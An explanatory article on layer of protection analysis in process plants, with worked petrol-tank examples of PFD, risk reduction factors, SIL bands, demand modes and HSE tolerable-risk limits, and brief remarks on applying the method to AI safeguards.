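# Layer of protection analysis: how process plants calculate required risk reduction, and whether the method can size AI safeguards

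## What layer of protection analysis is and where it came from

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method that chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots use to decide how reliable each of their safety functions must be. An analyst takes one way an accident could happen, estimates how often its cause occurs, multiplies that frequency by the probabilities that the existing protections fail, and compares the product with the highest frequency the company will accept. If the product is too high, the gap becomes a numerical requirement for the next protection. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes LOPA as a simplified quantitative tool that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. Its Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) published the first textbook on the method in 2001.

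### A tank that can overflow

A depot tank receives petrol by pipeline. A gauge measures the level, a control system displays it, and operators stop the transfer when the tank is nearly full. This ordinary equipment and its operators make up the basic process control system (BPCS). If the gauge sticks, the display shows a steady level while petrol keeps arriving. Unless something else intervenes, the tank overflows, the vapour ignites and the fire kills someone nearby.

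In LOPA, a scenario is one cause paired with one harmful consequence, such as the stuck gauge and the fatal fire. An operator who sends a delivery to the wrong tank could cause the same fire, but that is a second scenario. CEP's *LOPA*, a summary in AIChE's magazine, explains that analysts apply the method to one scenario at a time.

The stuck gauge is the initiating event, which is the failure, error or outside event that starts the scenario. Analysts state its frequency per year. The engineering consultancy Kenexis, in the training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, gives once in ten years as a typical figure for control loop failure. The tolerable frequency is the highest yearly frequency at which the company accepts the consequence, here a death.

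Some scenarios harm people only in particular circumstances. A conditional modifier is the probability of such a circumstance, for example that the vapour ignites or that a person is in the area. An enabling condition has to hold at the same time as the initiating event. For example, a water pipe that loses its electric heating freezes only if the weather is cold enough (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026, *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*). Bridges and Dowell, two of the method's originators who both now work as consultants, would rather analysts left out both kinds of factor, because people under pressure to reach an acceptable answer misuse them.

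Suppose the tank also has a second level sensor that sounds an alarm, and an operator who hears it can close the inlet valve in time. The sensor, alarm and operator together may count as an independent protection layer (IPL), which is a device, system or human action that can stop the scenario by itself and does not depend on the initiating event or on any other layer in the calculation. Each time the layer has to act is called a demand. An alarm that took its reading from the stuck gauge would not count, because it would not sound. Kenexis also excludes training and preventive maintenance, because a protection layer has to work after the initiating event has happened. Good maintenance makes the gauge less likely to stick, so its effect is counted in the frequency of the initiating event.

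The depot could add an automatic trip. A third sensor detects a very high level, a logic unit processes the signal, and a separate valve shuts off the flow without waiting for anyone. This combination of sensor, logic and final element is a safety instrumented function (SIF). The hardware and software that carry out one or more SIFs form a safety instrumented system. Engineers keep this system separate from the BPCS so that a fault in ordinary control does not also disable the trip.

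The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the probability that a layer fails to act when a demand occurs. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails, on average, on one demand in a hundred. The risk reduction factor (RRF) is one divided by the PFD, so this trip has an RRF of 100. The RRF describes the same performance but is easier to set as a target. Engineers group these values for SIFs into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs).

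| SIL, low-demand use | PFD | RRF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Low-demand use means that demands come no more than once a year, which should be true of an overflow trip. For functions that act more often or run continuously, the bands are defined by dangerous failures per hour, so the table above does not apply. Each band is also wide. Required RRFs of 15 and 90 both fall in SIL 1, though the second requires a trip six times as reliable, so a specification that gives only the level omits much of the analyst's result.

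A SIL applies to the whole function, so a valve advertised as suitable for SIL 2 is not enough by itself, because the sensor or the logic may be weaker. Kenexis compares the levels using a separator vessel that feeds a storage tank. Its typical SIL 1 design has one shut-off valve and one level sensor, separate from the sensor used for control. The SIL 2 design has two sensors, either of which can start the trip, and two valves, either of which can stop the flow. Duplicating parts is not enough to reach SIL 2. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for such systems, engineers judge a design on its redundancy, its calculated probability of dangerous failure and the quality of the work that went into it. The quality of the work matters because a mistake in the specification can defeat both sensors at once.

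### Between the hazard study and the full risk assessment

LOPA relies on another study to find the hazards, usually a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the best-known form of process hazard analysis. In a HAZOP, a team of engineers and operators goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time and considers what would happen if the flow, level, pressure or temperature departed from the design. The team compiles a broad list of scenarios, with the causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each. It then judges qualitatively, from experience, whether the safeguards are adequate.

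Full quantitative risk assessment (QRA) lies at the other extreme. Analysts build fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of smaller failures, and event trees, which trace an initiating event forward to its possible outcomes. They model how a release spreads, where it may ignite and how many people it would reach, then add up the results over many scenarios. This takes specialists and a lot of data.

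LOPA takes a scenario from the first kind of study and quantifies it with a small fraction of the effort the second requires. Kenexis presents the calculation as a simplified event tree. The tree forks at each protection layer into a success branch and a failure branch, and the analyst assumes that any layer that works stops the scenario completely. Only the path on which every layer fails leads to harm. A fuller model could include a valve that closes late and leaves a small spill, but LOPA can't represent such partial results. It also can't handle layers that share parts or causes of failure. Bridges and colleagues insist that the analyst has to go back to fault trees or event trees when the layers are not independent.

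Practitioners disagree about how much of a plant's risk should go through LOPA. Bridges and colleagues report that its originators expected companies to use it on 1 to 5 percent of the scenarios from a hazard study, mainly those that confused the team, though elsewhere in the same paper they put the upper end at 10 percent. Many companies now apply it to every scenario of medium or high risk, and some apply it to every scenario. Bridges and colleagues consider this wasteful. They argue that an experienced hazard team judges most cases just as well without LOPA, and that worksheets take time away from finding scenarios nobody has noticed. They estimate that the extra work is not justified for about 95 percent of scenarios.

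That figure comes from consulting experience with hundreds of clients, and the paper offers no controlled comparison of the two ways of judging. The paper concedes that LOPA gives more consistent decisions where the hazard team is inexperienced, and that companies which overuse it learn a good deal about what makes a protection layer valid. Its strongest argument concerns the order of the work, since a precise requirement for the overflow trip does nothing about a scenario that the hazard study missed.

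### What a team does in a session

A LOPA session starts from a scenario that the hazard study has already described. The team agrees on the consequence and its severity, which determines the tolerable frequency. They identify the initiating event and estimate its frequency, then decide whether each safeguard qualifies as a protection layer and, if so, what PFD to assign it. From these figures they calculate how often the consequence would occur with the existing layers in place. If that frequency is above the tolerable level, the team looks for ways to reduce the risk further. A SIF is one option, but a relief valve, a change to the process or a smaller inventory of dangerous material may work better.

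Bridges and colleagues complain that many teams ask which SIL a new trip needs before establishing that the present risk is too high or that a trip is the best remedy. As a result, plants end up with too many trips. Each one costs money to maintain and can shut the plant down when nothing is wrong. Operators must then restart the plant, which carries its own accident risks.

The worksheet preserves the reasoning. For the petrol tank it might contain the following entries.

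| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Consequence | Tank overflows, vapour ignites, one person dies |
| Tolerable frequency | The company's yearly limit for a single death |
| Initiating event | Level gauge sticks, once in ten years |
| Conditional modifiers | Probability of ignition; probability that someone is present |
| Existing layer | Operator closes the inlet valve after a separate alarm, PFD 0.1 |
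| Grounds for the credit | Separate sensor, written procedure, enough time to act |
| Upkeep | Sensor tests, alarm drills and records of both |
| Result | Remaining gap, and the RRF and SIL of any new trip |

The reasons for each credit and the maintenance behind it matter most to anyone who checks the study later, and Bridges and colleagues rank them, along with the detailed description of the scenario, as the most important contents of the record. Software helps little with these entries, because the explanations have to come from people who know the plant. The calculations are also simple, so Bridges and colleagues recommend an ordinary spreadsheet, even though one of them designed an early LOPA program.

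They also doubt that the work needs a team. They say the 2001 textbook mentioned LOPA teams only in passing, but many companies now require one, with a leader and a scribe. They think one trained analyst is usually enough, if that person sat in on the hazard study or can easily reach the plant's experts. Specifying a new SIF may then take two or three specialists, and usually one person checks that the finished design reaches the required SIL.

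### From company methods to an international standard

The idea of protective layers is older than the calculation. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *LOPA method*, citing CCPS, traces the idea to two publications. The first, from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, introduced the concept in the late 1980s and recommended that companies make it part of their management systems. The second was CCPS's 1993 guidelines on the safe automation of chemical processes.

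Several chemical companies then developed their own numerical methods. The conference abstract *LOPA: Performed When and By Who* (2019) credits Art Dowell at Rohm & Haas and William Bridges at ARCO Chemical and the consultancy JBF Associates with introducing LOPA in the mid-1990s. The companies were partly responding to early standards for safety instrumented systems. According to Bridges and colleagues, some of these standards would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence with little regard to the other protections in place. A tank with a good relief system and a reliable alarm might have needed the same trip as a tank with neither. Companies wanted to show that existing layers already provided part of the required risk reduction, and LOPA gave them a way to do so.

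In October 1997 several of them presented their methods at a CCPS conference on risk analysis, and attendees agreed that the field needed a book. A CCPS committee wrote it between 1997 and 2000, with Bridges and Dowell as principal authors, and it appeared in 2001 as *Layer of Protection Analysis: Simplified Process Risk Assessment*. A companion volume from about 2013 covers enabling conditions and conditional modifiers. Another, from 2015, gives more examples of initiating events and protection layers, with values for each and the management practices needed to support those values. Bridges was the main author of the 2015 volume until 2012, and he and his colleagues now criticise parts of both companion volumes.

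Use of LOPA grew quickly, and Bridges and colleagues think analysts have probably performed several million LOPAs. After the 2005 explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel depot, a joint group of industry and regulators suggested the method as a more consistent way to set integrity levels, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

Although LOPA is popular, international standards include it as only one of several methods for determining the required SIL. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants, and Part 1 implements the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 for that sector (IEC, 2016). Part 3 gives guidance on determining the required SIL, and LOPA first appeared in a draft of that part in late 1999. Bridges and colleagues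 point out that under IEC 61511 a qualitative hazard team may decide whether a SIF is necessary and assign it SIL 1 or 2, while the standards recommend LOPA or a similar study for SIL 3 and above.

The current edition of IEC 61511 is the second, from 2016, with a 2017 amendment to Part 1. IEC (2026) still included those texts in the complete set it issued in February 2026. The general standard, IEC 61508, is closer to change. Its second edition, from 2010, remains in force, but The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* expects the third in early 2027. Voting on the new Part 1 is due to close on 13 November 2026. Its changes, according to IEC (2026), include a sharper distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the design quality that a system achieves, more detailed rules on staff competence, and a clarification of the scope with regard to artificial intelligence, human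 factors and security. The requirements related to that clarification cover only the hazard and risk analysis and refer to outside guidance. For Part 5, which contains the example methods for determining SILs, IEC (2026) lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts, so there is no sign of a new way to calculate requirements.

The method set out in the 2001 textbook is still the one in use, and its central condition still applies. Bridges and colleagues maintain that the arithmetic gives a sound order-of-magnitude estimate if users follow the rules. They also report that users often take frequencies and failure probabilities from published lists without checking that their own equipment performs as well. A worksheet completed that way still produces a SIL that looks as exact as one based on checked figures. Developers of AI systems also place several safeguards in sequence,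 and they would face the same difficulty if they borrowed the method. When does this calculation give a reliable requirement?

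## Calculating the risk reduction a safety function must supply

In LOPA, the analyst divides the tolerable frequency of an accident by its yearly frequency with only the existing protections. The result is the highest PFD the new safety function may have. Whether that result is reliable depends on which layers the analyst counts as protection against each cause, and on how often the new function will have to act.

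### Why layers multiply and causes add

In another version of the petrol tank example, the only change is that the high-level alarm takes its reading from the ordinary gauge instead of its own sensor.

Operators send a delivery to the wrong tank 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. The gauge works during such a delivery, so the alarm sounds as the level rises, and the operator closes the inlet valve nine times in ten. The alarm and operator together therefore have a PFD of 0.1, and the tank overflows 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year. If the probability of ignition is 0.5 and the probability that someone is present is 0.2, the conditional modifiers multiply to 0.1. Fatal fires from wrong-tank deliveries then happen 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 times a year.

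Each multiplication keeps only the fraction of events that gets past one more obstacle. That fraction has to be right for the events that got past the earlier obstacles. If operators who send petrol to the wrong tank are also slow to answer alarms, 0.1 is too low for the alarm in this scenario. The consultancy Primatech says analysts may multiply this way only if all the events in the scenario are independent.

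The analyst combines causes differently, by adding their frequencies. A stuck gauge leads to the same fire as a misdirected delivery, so fires from one cause add to fires from the other. This counts an accident twice if the gauge sticks during a wrong-tank delivery, but with causes this rare the overlap is negligible.

After the Buncefield explosion, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published the full calculation for fuel tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). For each initiating event, the analyst multiplies the event's yearly frequency by the probabilities of any enabling conditions, the PFDs of the layers that protect against that event, and the conditional modifiers. The analyst then adds up the products for all initiating events.

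A new function that can act against every cause multiplies this whole sum by its own PFD. The result must not exceed the tolerable frequency, so the requirement is:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ sum over causes of (initiating frequency × conditional modifiers × PFDs of the layers valid for that cause)

The tank has no enabling condition, but if it had one, its probability would be another factor inside the brackets. If the new function could stop only some of the causes, accidents from the other causes would use up part of the tolerable frequency, and the function would have to keep accidents from the causes it could stop within the remainder.

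### The tank with both causes

Suppose the company tolerates this fatal fire 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. The gauge sticks 0.1 times a year. The gauge drives the alarm, so the alarm gets no credit against a stuck gauge, and its factor in that row is 1.

| Cause | Times a year | Conditional modifiers | PFD of alarm and operator | Fatal fires a year without a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
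| Gauge sticks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) | 0.01 |
| Delivery to the wrong tank | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Both causes | | | | 0.012 |

Dividing 0.00001 by 0.012 gives a required PFD of about 0.00083. Its inverse is an RRF of 1,200, which falls in SIL 3.

If the analyst credits the alarm against both causes, the first row falls to 0.001, the sum to 0.003 and the required RRF to 300, which is SIL 2. A trip built to that figure would leave 0.012 ÷ 300 = 0.00004 fatal fires a year, four times the limit, although the worksheet would show the limit exactly met. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* prohibits this mistake by giving no credit to equipment from a control loop whose failure is the initiating event.

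The requirement is also weaker if an analyst treats the two causes as separate scenarios and compares each with the full tolerable frequency, instead of adding them first. The stuck gauge alone requires an RRF of 1,000, and the wrong-tank delivery alone requires 200. A trip with an RRF of 1,000 would still leave 0.000012 fatal fires a year, slightly above the limit. The error is small with two unequal causes, but with ten equal ones the accident would happen ten times as often as the company allows. Primatech finds limits for single scenarios easier to understand and limits for the total more representative of the risk. HSE tells the team to add the causes together before comparing the total with the limit.

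Another way to control the total is to divide the tolerable frequency among the sources of risk in advance. One exercise in The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples* allows each of ten sources in the same place a tenth of the limit. Another exercise, with a single cause, shows that the order of the divisions does not matter. The tolerable frequency of a death is 0.00001 a year, and one process failure in ten leads to a death, so the process failure may happen 0.0001 times a year. It actually happens 0.05 times a year, so the protection needs a PFD of 0.002 (0.0001 / 0.05), or SIL 2.

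The modifiers belong inside the brackets because they can differ between causes. Primatech gives the example of a crane that drops its load on the plant and causes a release. Sparks or the crane's engine provide the ignition, and the crane's operator is there by definition, so the probabilities of ignition and presence are both 1. At the tank, someone might go out to look when the alarm sounds during a wrong-tank delivery. The probability of presence for that cause would then rise from 0.2 to 1 and its contribution from 0.002 to 0.01, which would raise the required RRF from 1,200 to 2,000.

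An analyst can also apply a correction that the frequency already includes. Suppose a pump runs four hours a day and the plant has counted its failures per calendar year. That count already reflects the idle hours, so multiplying it by 4/24 takes credit for them twice.

Many companies replace the arithmetic with credits, each worth a factor of ten. In one version that Kenexis teaches, a table gives the number of credits a scenario needs, and the team subtracts the credits for its existing layers. If a scenario needs three credits and the plant has one for an operator response and one for a pair of check valves, one credit remains, so the safety function needs an RRF of 10. Subtracting credits is equivalent to dividing by powers of ten, so the method works for a single cause. It does not add causes together, so a team needs another way to account for an accident that has several.

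Readers of worksheets should also check which frequency is divided by which. Primatech divides the tolerable frequency by the estimated one and calls the result the "risk reduction required", although it is a PFD, not an RRF. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, which reprints explanatory text from the IEC, likewise calls the inverted ratio the "risk reduction factor".

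The figure of 1,200 is approximate, because nobody knows the reliability of a tank gauge well enough to say whether it sticks 0.1 or 0.08 times a year. At 0.08, the sum would be 0.010 and the required PFD would be 0.001, which is the edge of SIL 2. HSE recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the team varies the uncertain inputs and sees whether the conclusion changes. Here it does, and a careful team would probably specify SIL 3 or look for another way to reduce the risk, such as giving the alarm its own sensor. If that made the alarm valid against both causes, the RRF of 300 would be correct.

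### How failure rate and testing determine a PFD

Whether a real trip meets the required PFD depends on how often the trip breaks and how long it stays broken.

An overflow trip is idle almost all the time, and ordinary operation never uses its valve. If the valve seizes, the fault stays hidden until the tank overfills or until technicians carry out a proof test, in which they check that the function works and repair any fault they find.

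Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the PFD of such a device from two quantities. The first, λ, is its rate of dangerous hidden failures, meaning those that would stop it from acting and that nobody would notice in normal operation. The second, τ, is the time between proof tests. If λ is constant, the probability that the device has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when the value is small. This probability starts at zero after each test and rises in an almost straight line to λτ just before the next one. Its average is half the final value:

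average PFD = λτ / 2

The same result follows from counting the time out of service. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. With λ failures a year, each lasting τ/2 on average, the device is out of service for a fraction λτ/2 of the time, which is also the probability that it is broken when a demand occurs at a random moment. For example, a trip that fails 0.02 times a year and is tested yearly has an average PFD of 0.01, or an RRF of 100.

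A single site rarely has enough failures to check λ from its own data. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a device with a rate of two dangerous failures per million hours, tested yearly, would go about 56 years before its first failure. Even at an installation with 25 such devices, tests would find a failed one only about once every two years.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault, that the device is as good as new afterwards, and that testing and repair take almost no time. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows how much the first assumption matters. An imaginary shut-off valve fails dangerously 0.016 times a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test only every four years, so the PFD is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. Technicians can also move the valve partway every three months without stopping production. This partial test reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid,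 which together account for 0.009 failures a year. The remaining 0.007 come from faults it does not reveal, such as a valve that fails to close completely. Adding the partial test lowers the PFD to 0.015. Faults that only the full test can find contribute 0.014 of that, so the PFD would stay above 0.014 even if technicians did the partial test every hour.

Engineers calculate the PFD of a complete safety function by adding the PFDs of its sensor, logic and valve. They add them because a failure in any one part can disable the whole function, and the sum is accurate as long as the values are small.

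The tank's trip needs a PFD of 0.00083. A single chain of sensor, logic and valve that fails 0.02 times a year would reach this only if it were tested every month. Even then it would not qualify for SIL 3, because IEC 61511 requires a SIL 3 function to keep working after one hardware fault (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025, *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*). The plant would therefore need duplicate parts, and the simple formula for one device would no longer apply.

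### When demands come often

The calculation of the required PFD multiplied the demand rate by the probability that the trip fails. This is sound for the tank. The stuck gauge places 0.1 demands a year on the trip, and wrong-tank deliveries that get past the alarm add another 0.02, so the trip has to act about once in eight years. A yearly test will usually find a hidden fault long before the next demand.

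Suppose, though, that operators stop watching the level and let the trip end every delivery, a hundred times a year. The trip still fails 0.02 times a year and is tested yearly, so its average PFD is still 0.01. Multiplying 100 by 0.01 gives one overflow a year, which is too high, because the trip breaks only once in fifty years and no delivery overflows the tank while the trip works.

When the trip fails, the next delivery arrives within a few days and the tank overflows. The overflow reveals the fault, and the depot repairs it before taking more petrol. Each failure can therefore cause at most one overflow, so the true overflow rate cannot exceed about 0.02 a year. The multiplication gives a figure fifty times too high because it counts an overflow for each of the fifty deliveries that would arrive, on average, between a failure and the next test.

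King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, shows the same contradiction with 0.04 failures a year, for which the product is an impossible two accidents a year. King, a reliability specialist at ABB Consulting, takes a better formula from a book by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. With D for the number of demands a year and H for the number of accidents, it is:

H = λ(1 − e^(−Dτ/2))

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one demand arrives during the average hidden period, τ/2, if demands come at random. Multiplying it by the failure rate, λ, gives H, the number of failures a year that are still undetected when a demand arrives. When D is small, the bracket is close to Dτ/2, so H is close to D × λτ/2, the usual product of demand rate and PFD. As D grows, the bracket approaches 1 and H levels off at λ. The formula applies to a single device or chain and is approximate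 because real hidden periods vary around their average.

For the trip with 0.02 failures a year and a yearly test, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year, demand rate × PFD | Accidents a year, King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00098 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0079 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 |

The product exceeds the failure rate when demands come more than twice as often as tests, since Dτ/2 is then greater than 1. An older edition of IEC 61508 used this limit. It counted a function as being in low-demand use only if demands came at most once a year and at most twice as often as proof tests, a definition that Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, still lists. The current definition keeps only the once-a-year limit.

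Dropping the second condition matters for equipment with long test intervals. HSE's valve, which is tested every four years, would count as low-demand if it had to act once a year. Without the partial tests its PFD is 0.032, so multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives 0.032 accidents a year, even though the valve fails only 0.016 times a year. HSE gives inspectors a safer rule of thumb, which is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1. The result is 4 for the valve and 0.12 for the tank's trip, which is tested yearly.

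### The per-hour scale

For high-demand use, meaning more than one demand a year, and for continuous use, the per-hour bands are as follows.

| SIL, high-demand or continuous use | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Approximate failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.009 to 0.09 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.0009 to 0.009 |
| 3 | 10 to 100 | 0.00009 to 0.0009 |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | 0.000009 to 0.00009 |

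In continuous use, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, as railway signals do. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* (Lundteigen and Rausand) explains the two measures by the consequences of failure. A rarely used function can be broken for months without harm, so engineers need the probability that it is broken when a demand arrives. If a frequently used function fails, an accident may follow directly, so they need to know how often it fails. The two scales nearly coincide at one demand a year, when a SIL 1 function allows about 0.01 to 0.1 accidents a year by the PFD scale and about 0.009 to 0.09 by the per-hour scale.

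The calculation of the requirement also changes. It leaves out the causes and any layers that act before the function, because a demand will soon follow a failure whatever the exact demand rate. It multiplies the function's failure rate by the probability that nothing else prevents harm after the function fails.

King applies this to an oil and gas project. A drum collects waste gas on its way to a compressor, and a safety function opens a valve if the pressure gets too high. The engineers had expected few demands, but operators with experience of similar plants estimated 22 a year. If the function fails, a bursting disc and a second relief device can each prevent the explosion, each with a PFD of 0.01, and a further factor of 0.2 applies. The tolerable frequency is 0.000001 a year. Dividing it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 gives a permitted failure rate of 0.05 a year, or about 5,700 per billion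 hours, which is SIL 1. The low-demand calculation, with 22 demands a year, would have given a PFD of 0.0023, which is SIL 2. In King's view, the plant would then have paid for a better function than it needed.

King consulted specialists and concluded that such functions may make up as much as 10 percent of safety functions in the process industries. The 10 percent figure comes from a pharmaceutical plant where 1 of 10 functions qualified. Across the five groups in King's table, 8 of 273 functions, or about 3 percent, were in high-demand use. An analyst could work for years without meeting one, which may explain why King found that many practitioners do not recognise them.

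The choice between the two measures is less clear when demands come a few times a year. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 permits either measure in high-demand use but gives no guidance on choosing. They work through a flare system with a tolerable frequency of 0.0001 a year, where a mechanical relief device with an implied PFD of 0.01 backs up the safety function. At two demands a year, the function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. At twenty, it needs 0.0005, which is SIL 3, and technicians would have to test the same equipment 36 times a year to achieve that. Such frequent testing would disrupt production and wear out the parts.

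On the per-hour scale, the same system is allowed 0.01 dangerous failures a year, however many demands there are. That is about 1,100 per billion hours, near the strict end of SIL 1. The components in the example fail about 4,100 times per billion hours, which is within the SIL 1 band but misses the actual requirement. More testing would not help on this scale, so one method requires very frequent tests and the other requires better hardware. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest a testing strategy that also gives credit for successful responses to real demands, since each proper opening shows that the valve works.

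For a single device in this middle range, both simple figures err on the safe side, because the true accident rate is lower than both the product and the failure rate. This may not hold for duplicate devices. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) simulated a function with two channels, either of which could do the job. As demands became more frequent, the standard PFD calculation increasingly overstated the accident rate. The standard high-demand calculation could understate it.

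This is because demands also serve as tests. When demands are very frequent, the plant quickly discovers the failure of one channel and repairs it before the other fails. The high-demand formula depends on this quick discovery. With only a few demands a year, the first failure can stay hidden until the other channel fails too. Eisinger and colleagues recommend a more detailed simulation for any function in or near this range. They add that a demand replaces a test only if the plant checks the individual components afterwards and records the results.

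### Hidden faults and fresh failures

The argument against multiplying a hundred demands by a PFD of 0.01 assumed that the trip, once broken, would fail on every demand until someone repaired it. Other protections fail on some demands and work on others. An operator may miss one alarm in a hundred and respond properly to the next. A program may handle almost every input correctly but give the wrong answer for a few unusual combinations of readings.

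In the simplest model of such failures, called a Bernoulli process, each demand has the same probability p of failure, regardless of what happened on earlier demands. Multiplying the demand rate by p then gives the correct accident rate at any number of demands. With p = 0.01 and a hundred demands a year, the result is one accident a year, because one failure does nothing to prevent another. The trip with the hidden fault had the same PFD and the same number of demands, but it could allow at most 0.02 accidents a year.

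*Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* examines the difference for software. The average PFD in IEC 61508 measures unavailability, the share of time for which equipment cannot respond. A program with a design error may be fully available, start correctly and still produce the wrong result for certain inputs. A yearly test that restores the equipment to its original condition does not remove the error, because it has been there since the programmer wrote it. λτ/2 therefore gives no information about this kind of failure.

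Software can also fail persistently. A program that hangs, like a seized valve, will not respond to further demands until someone restarts it. To estimate p from experience, engineers therefore have to separate the demands on which the program started properly from those on which it was already stuck. They also have to notice wrong results that a simultaneous hardware fault might hide. The model also requires the demands to be statistically independent, which is doubtful if the same unusual conditions tend to recur.

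For a function with both kinds of failure, an analyst can add the two accident rates when they are small. Suppose the trip has 0.02 hidden failures a year, is tested yearly, and has a software error that makes it fail on one demand in a thousand. At 0.1 demands a year, the hidden failures cause about 0.001 accidents a year and the software error causes 0.0001. At a hundred demands a year, the hidden failures cause 0.02 and the software error causes 0.1. More frequent demands therefore make the software error the main cause of accidents.

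The kind of failure also affects the requirement for a function that acts often. Suppose the tank's trip ended a hundred deliveries a year, with a tolerable frequency of 0.00001 a year and modifiers of 0.1. If its failures were persistent, it could have at most 0.0001 of them a year, or about 11 per billion hours, which is within SIL 3. If each delivery instead carried a separate chance of failure, the trip could fail on only one delivery in a million, a tenth of the lowest PFD in SIL 4. A filter that screens every request to an AI model also acts constantly, so a developer would have to find out which kind of failure it has before setting a requirement for it.

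## Where the tolerable frequency comes from

The petrol tank's trip needed an RRF of 1,200 because the company would accept one fatal fire in 100,000 years. Someone has to decide how many deaths are acceptable, because a depot can't measure that the way it can count how often its gauges stick or its operators send petrol to the wrong tank. The decision affects the required RRF as much as any failure rate does.

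Radiation protection shows the difference between the two kinds of number. Britain's 1985 regulations allowed a radiation worker a dose of 50 millisieverts a year. According to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*, data from 1977 implied that this dose would give about 1 in 1,600 workers a fatal cancer. That risk was within the 1 in 1,000 limit regulators had already accepted for workers.

Scientists later raised their estimate of the danger from radiation. In a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, now published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), HSE put the risk from 100 mSv at about 5 in 1,000, which makes the risk from 50 mSv about 1 in 400. The higher estimate led to new official guidance that effectively limited workers to 20 mSv a year, which brings the risk back to 1 in 1,000, the level accepted before.

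### The British limits

British law requires companies to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out how the regulator judges whether they have done so. Above an upper limit, HSE regards a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below a lower limit, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE does not usually ask for more. Between the limits, people tolerate the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, as long as the company keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

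HSE combined several principles in this framework because each had failed on its own. Setting the same maximum risk for everyone can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits puts no limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology would make furniture factories as clean as medicine factories. HSE therefore sets a maximum risk, weighs costs against benefits below it, and expects good practice throughout.

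For the risk of death, HSE suggests these limits.

| Person at risk | Intolerable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

HSE chose the lower limit by comparing it with the risks of everyday life. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any one year is about 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the limit. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, and people accept that risk for the benefits electricity brings, including the many more lives it saves.

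The upper limit for workers comes from HSE's work on nuclear power. HSE judged that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers could tolerate for much of their working lives. It set the limit ten times lower for the public, who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. The 1992 document gives a similar reason for setting lower radiation doses for the public. Workers know the risks and have some choice, while the public cannot choose and includes people who are especially susceptible.

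These upper limits seldom determine whether a risk is tolerable. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers died in farming, forestry and related industries, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates are far below the limit for workers, although a few people may face a much greater risk than their industry's average. HSE says that the limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, and that all its figures are guidelines to apply with common sense.

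An accident at a chemical works could kill 50 neighbours at once even if each neighbour's risk is within these limits. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It regards the risk from a single major site as intolerable if the estimated frequency of such an accident is above once in 5,000 years.

HSE based this figure on a political judgement about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where a major accident could have affected the surrounding population. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so applying it to harm from an AI system would need its own justification.

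HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* extended this single point into a line. COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards, the British regulations for sites with large quantities of dangerous substances. Each point on the line pairs a number of deaths with the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, and the product of the two is constant. Fifty deaths at 0.0002 a year give a product of 0.01, so the line allows accidents with ten or more deaths at a frequency of 0.001 a year. The broadly acceptable region begins at frequencies a hundred times lower.

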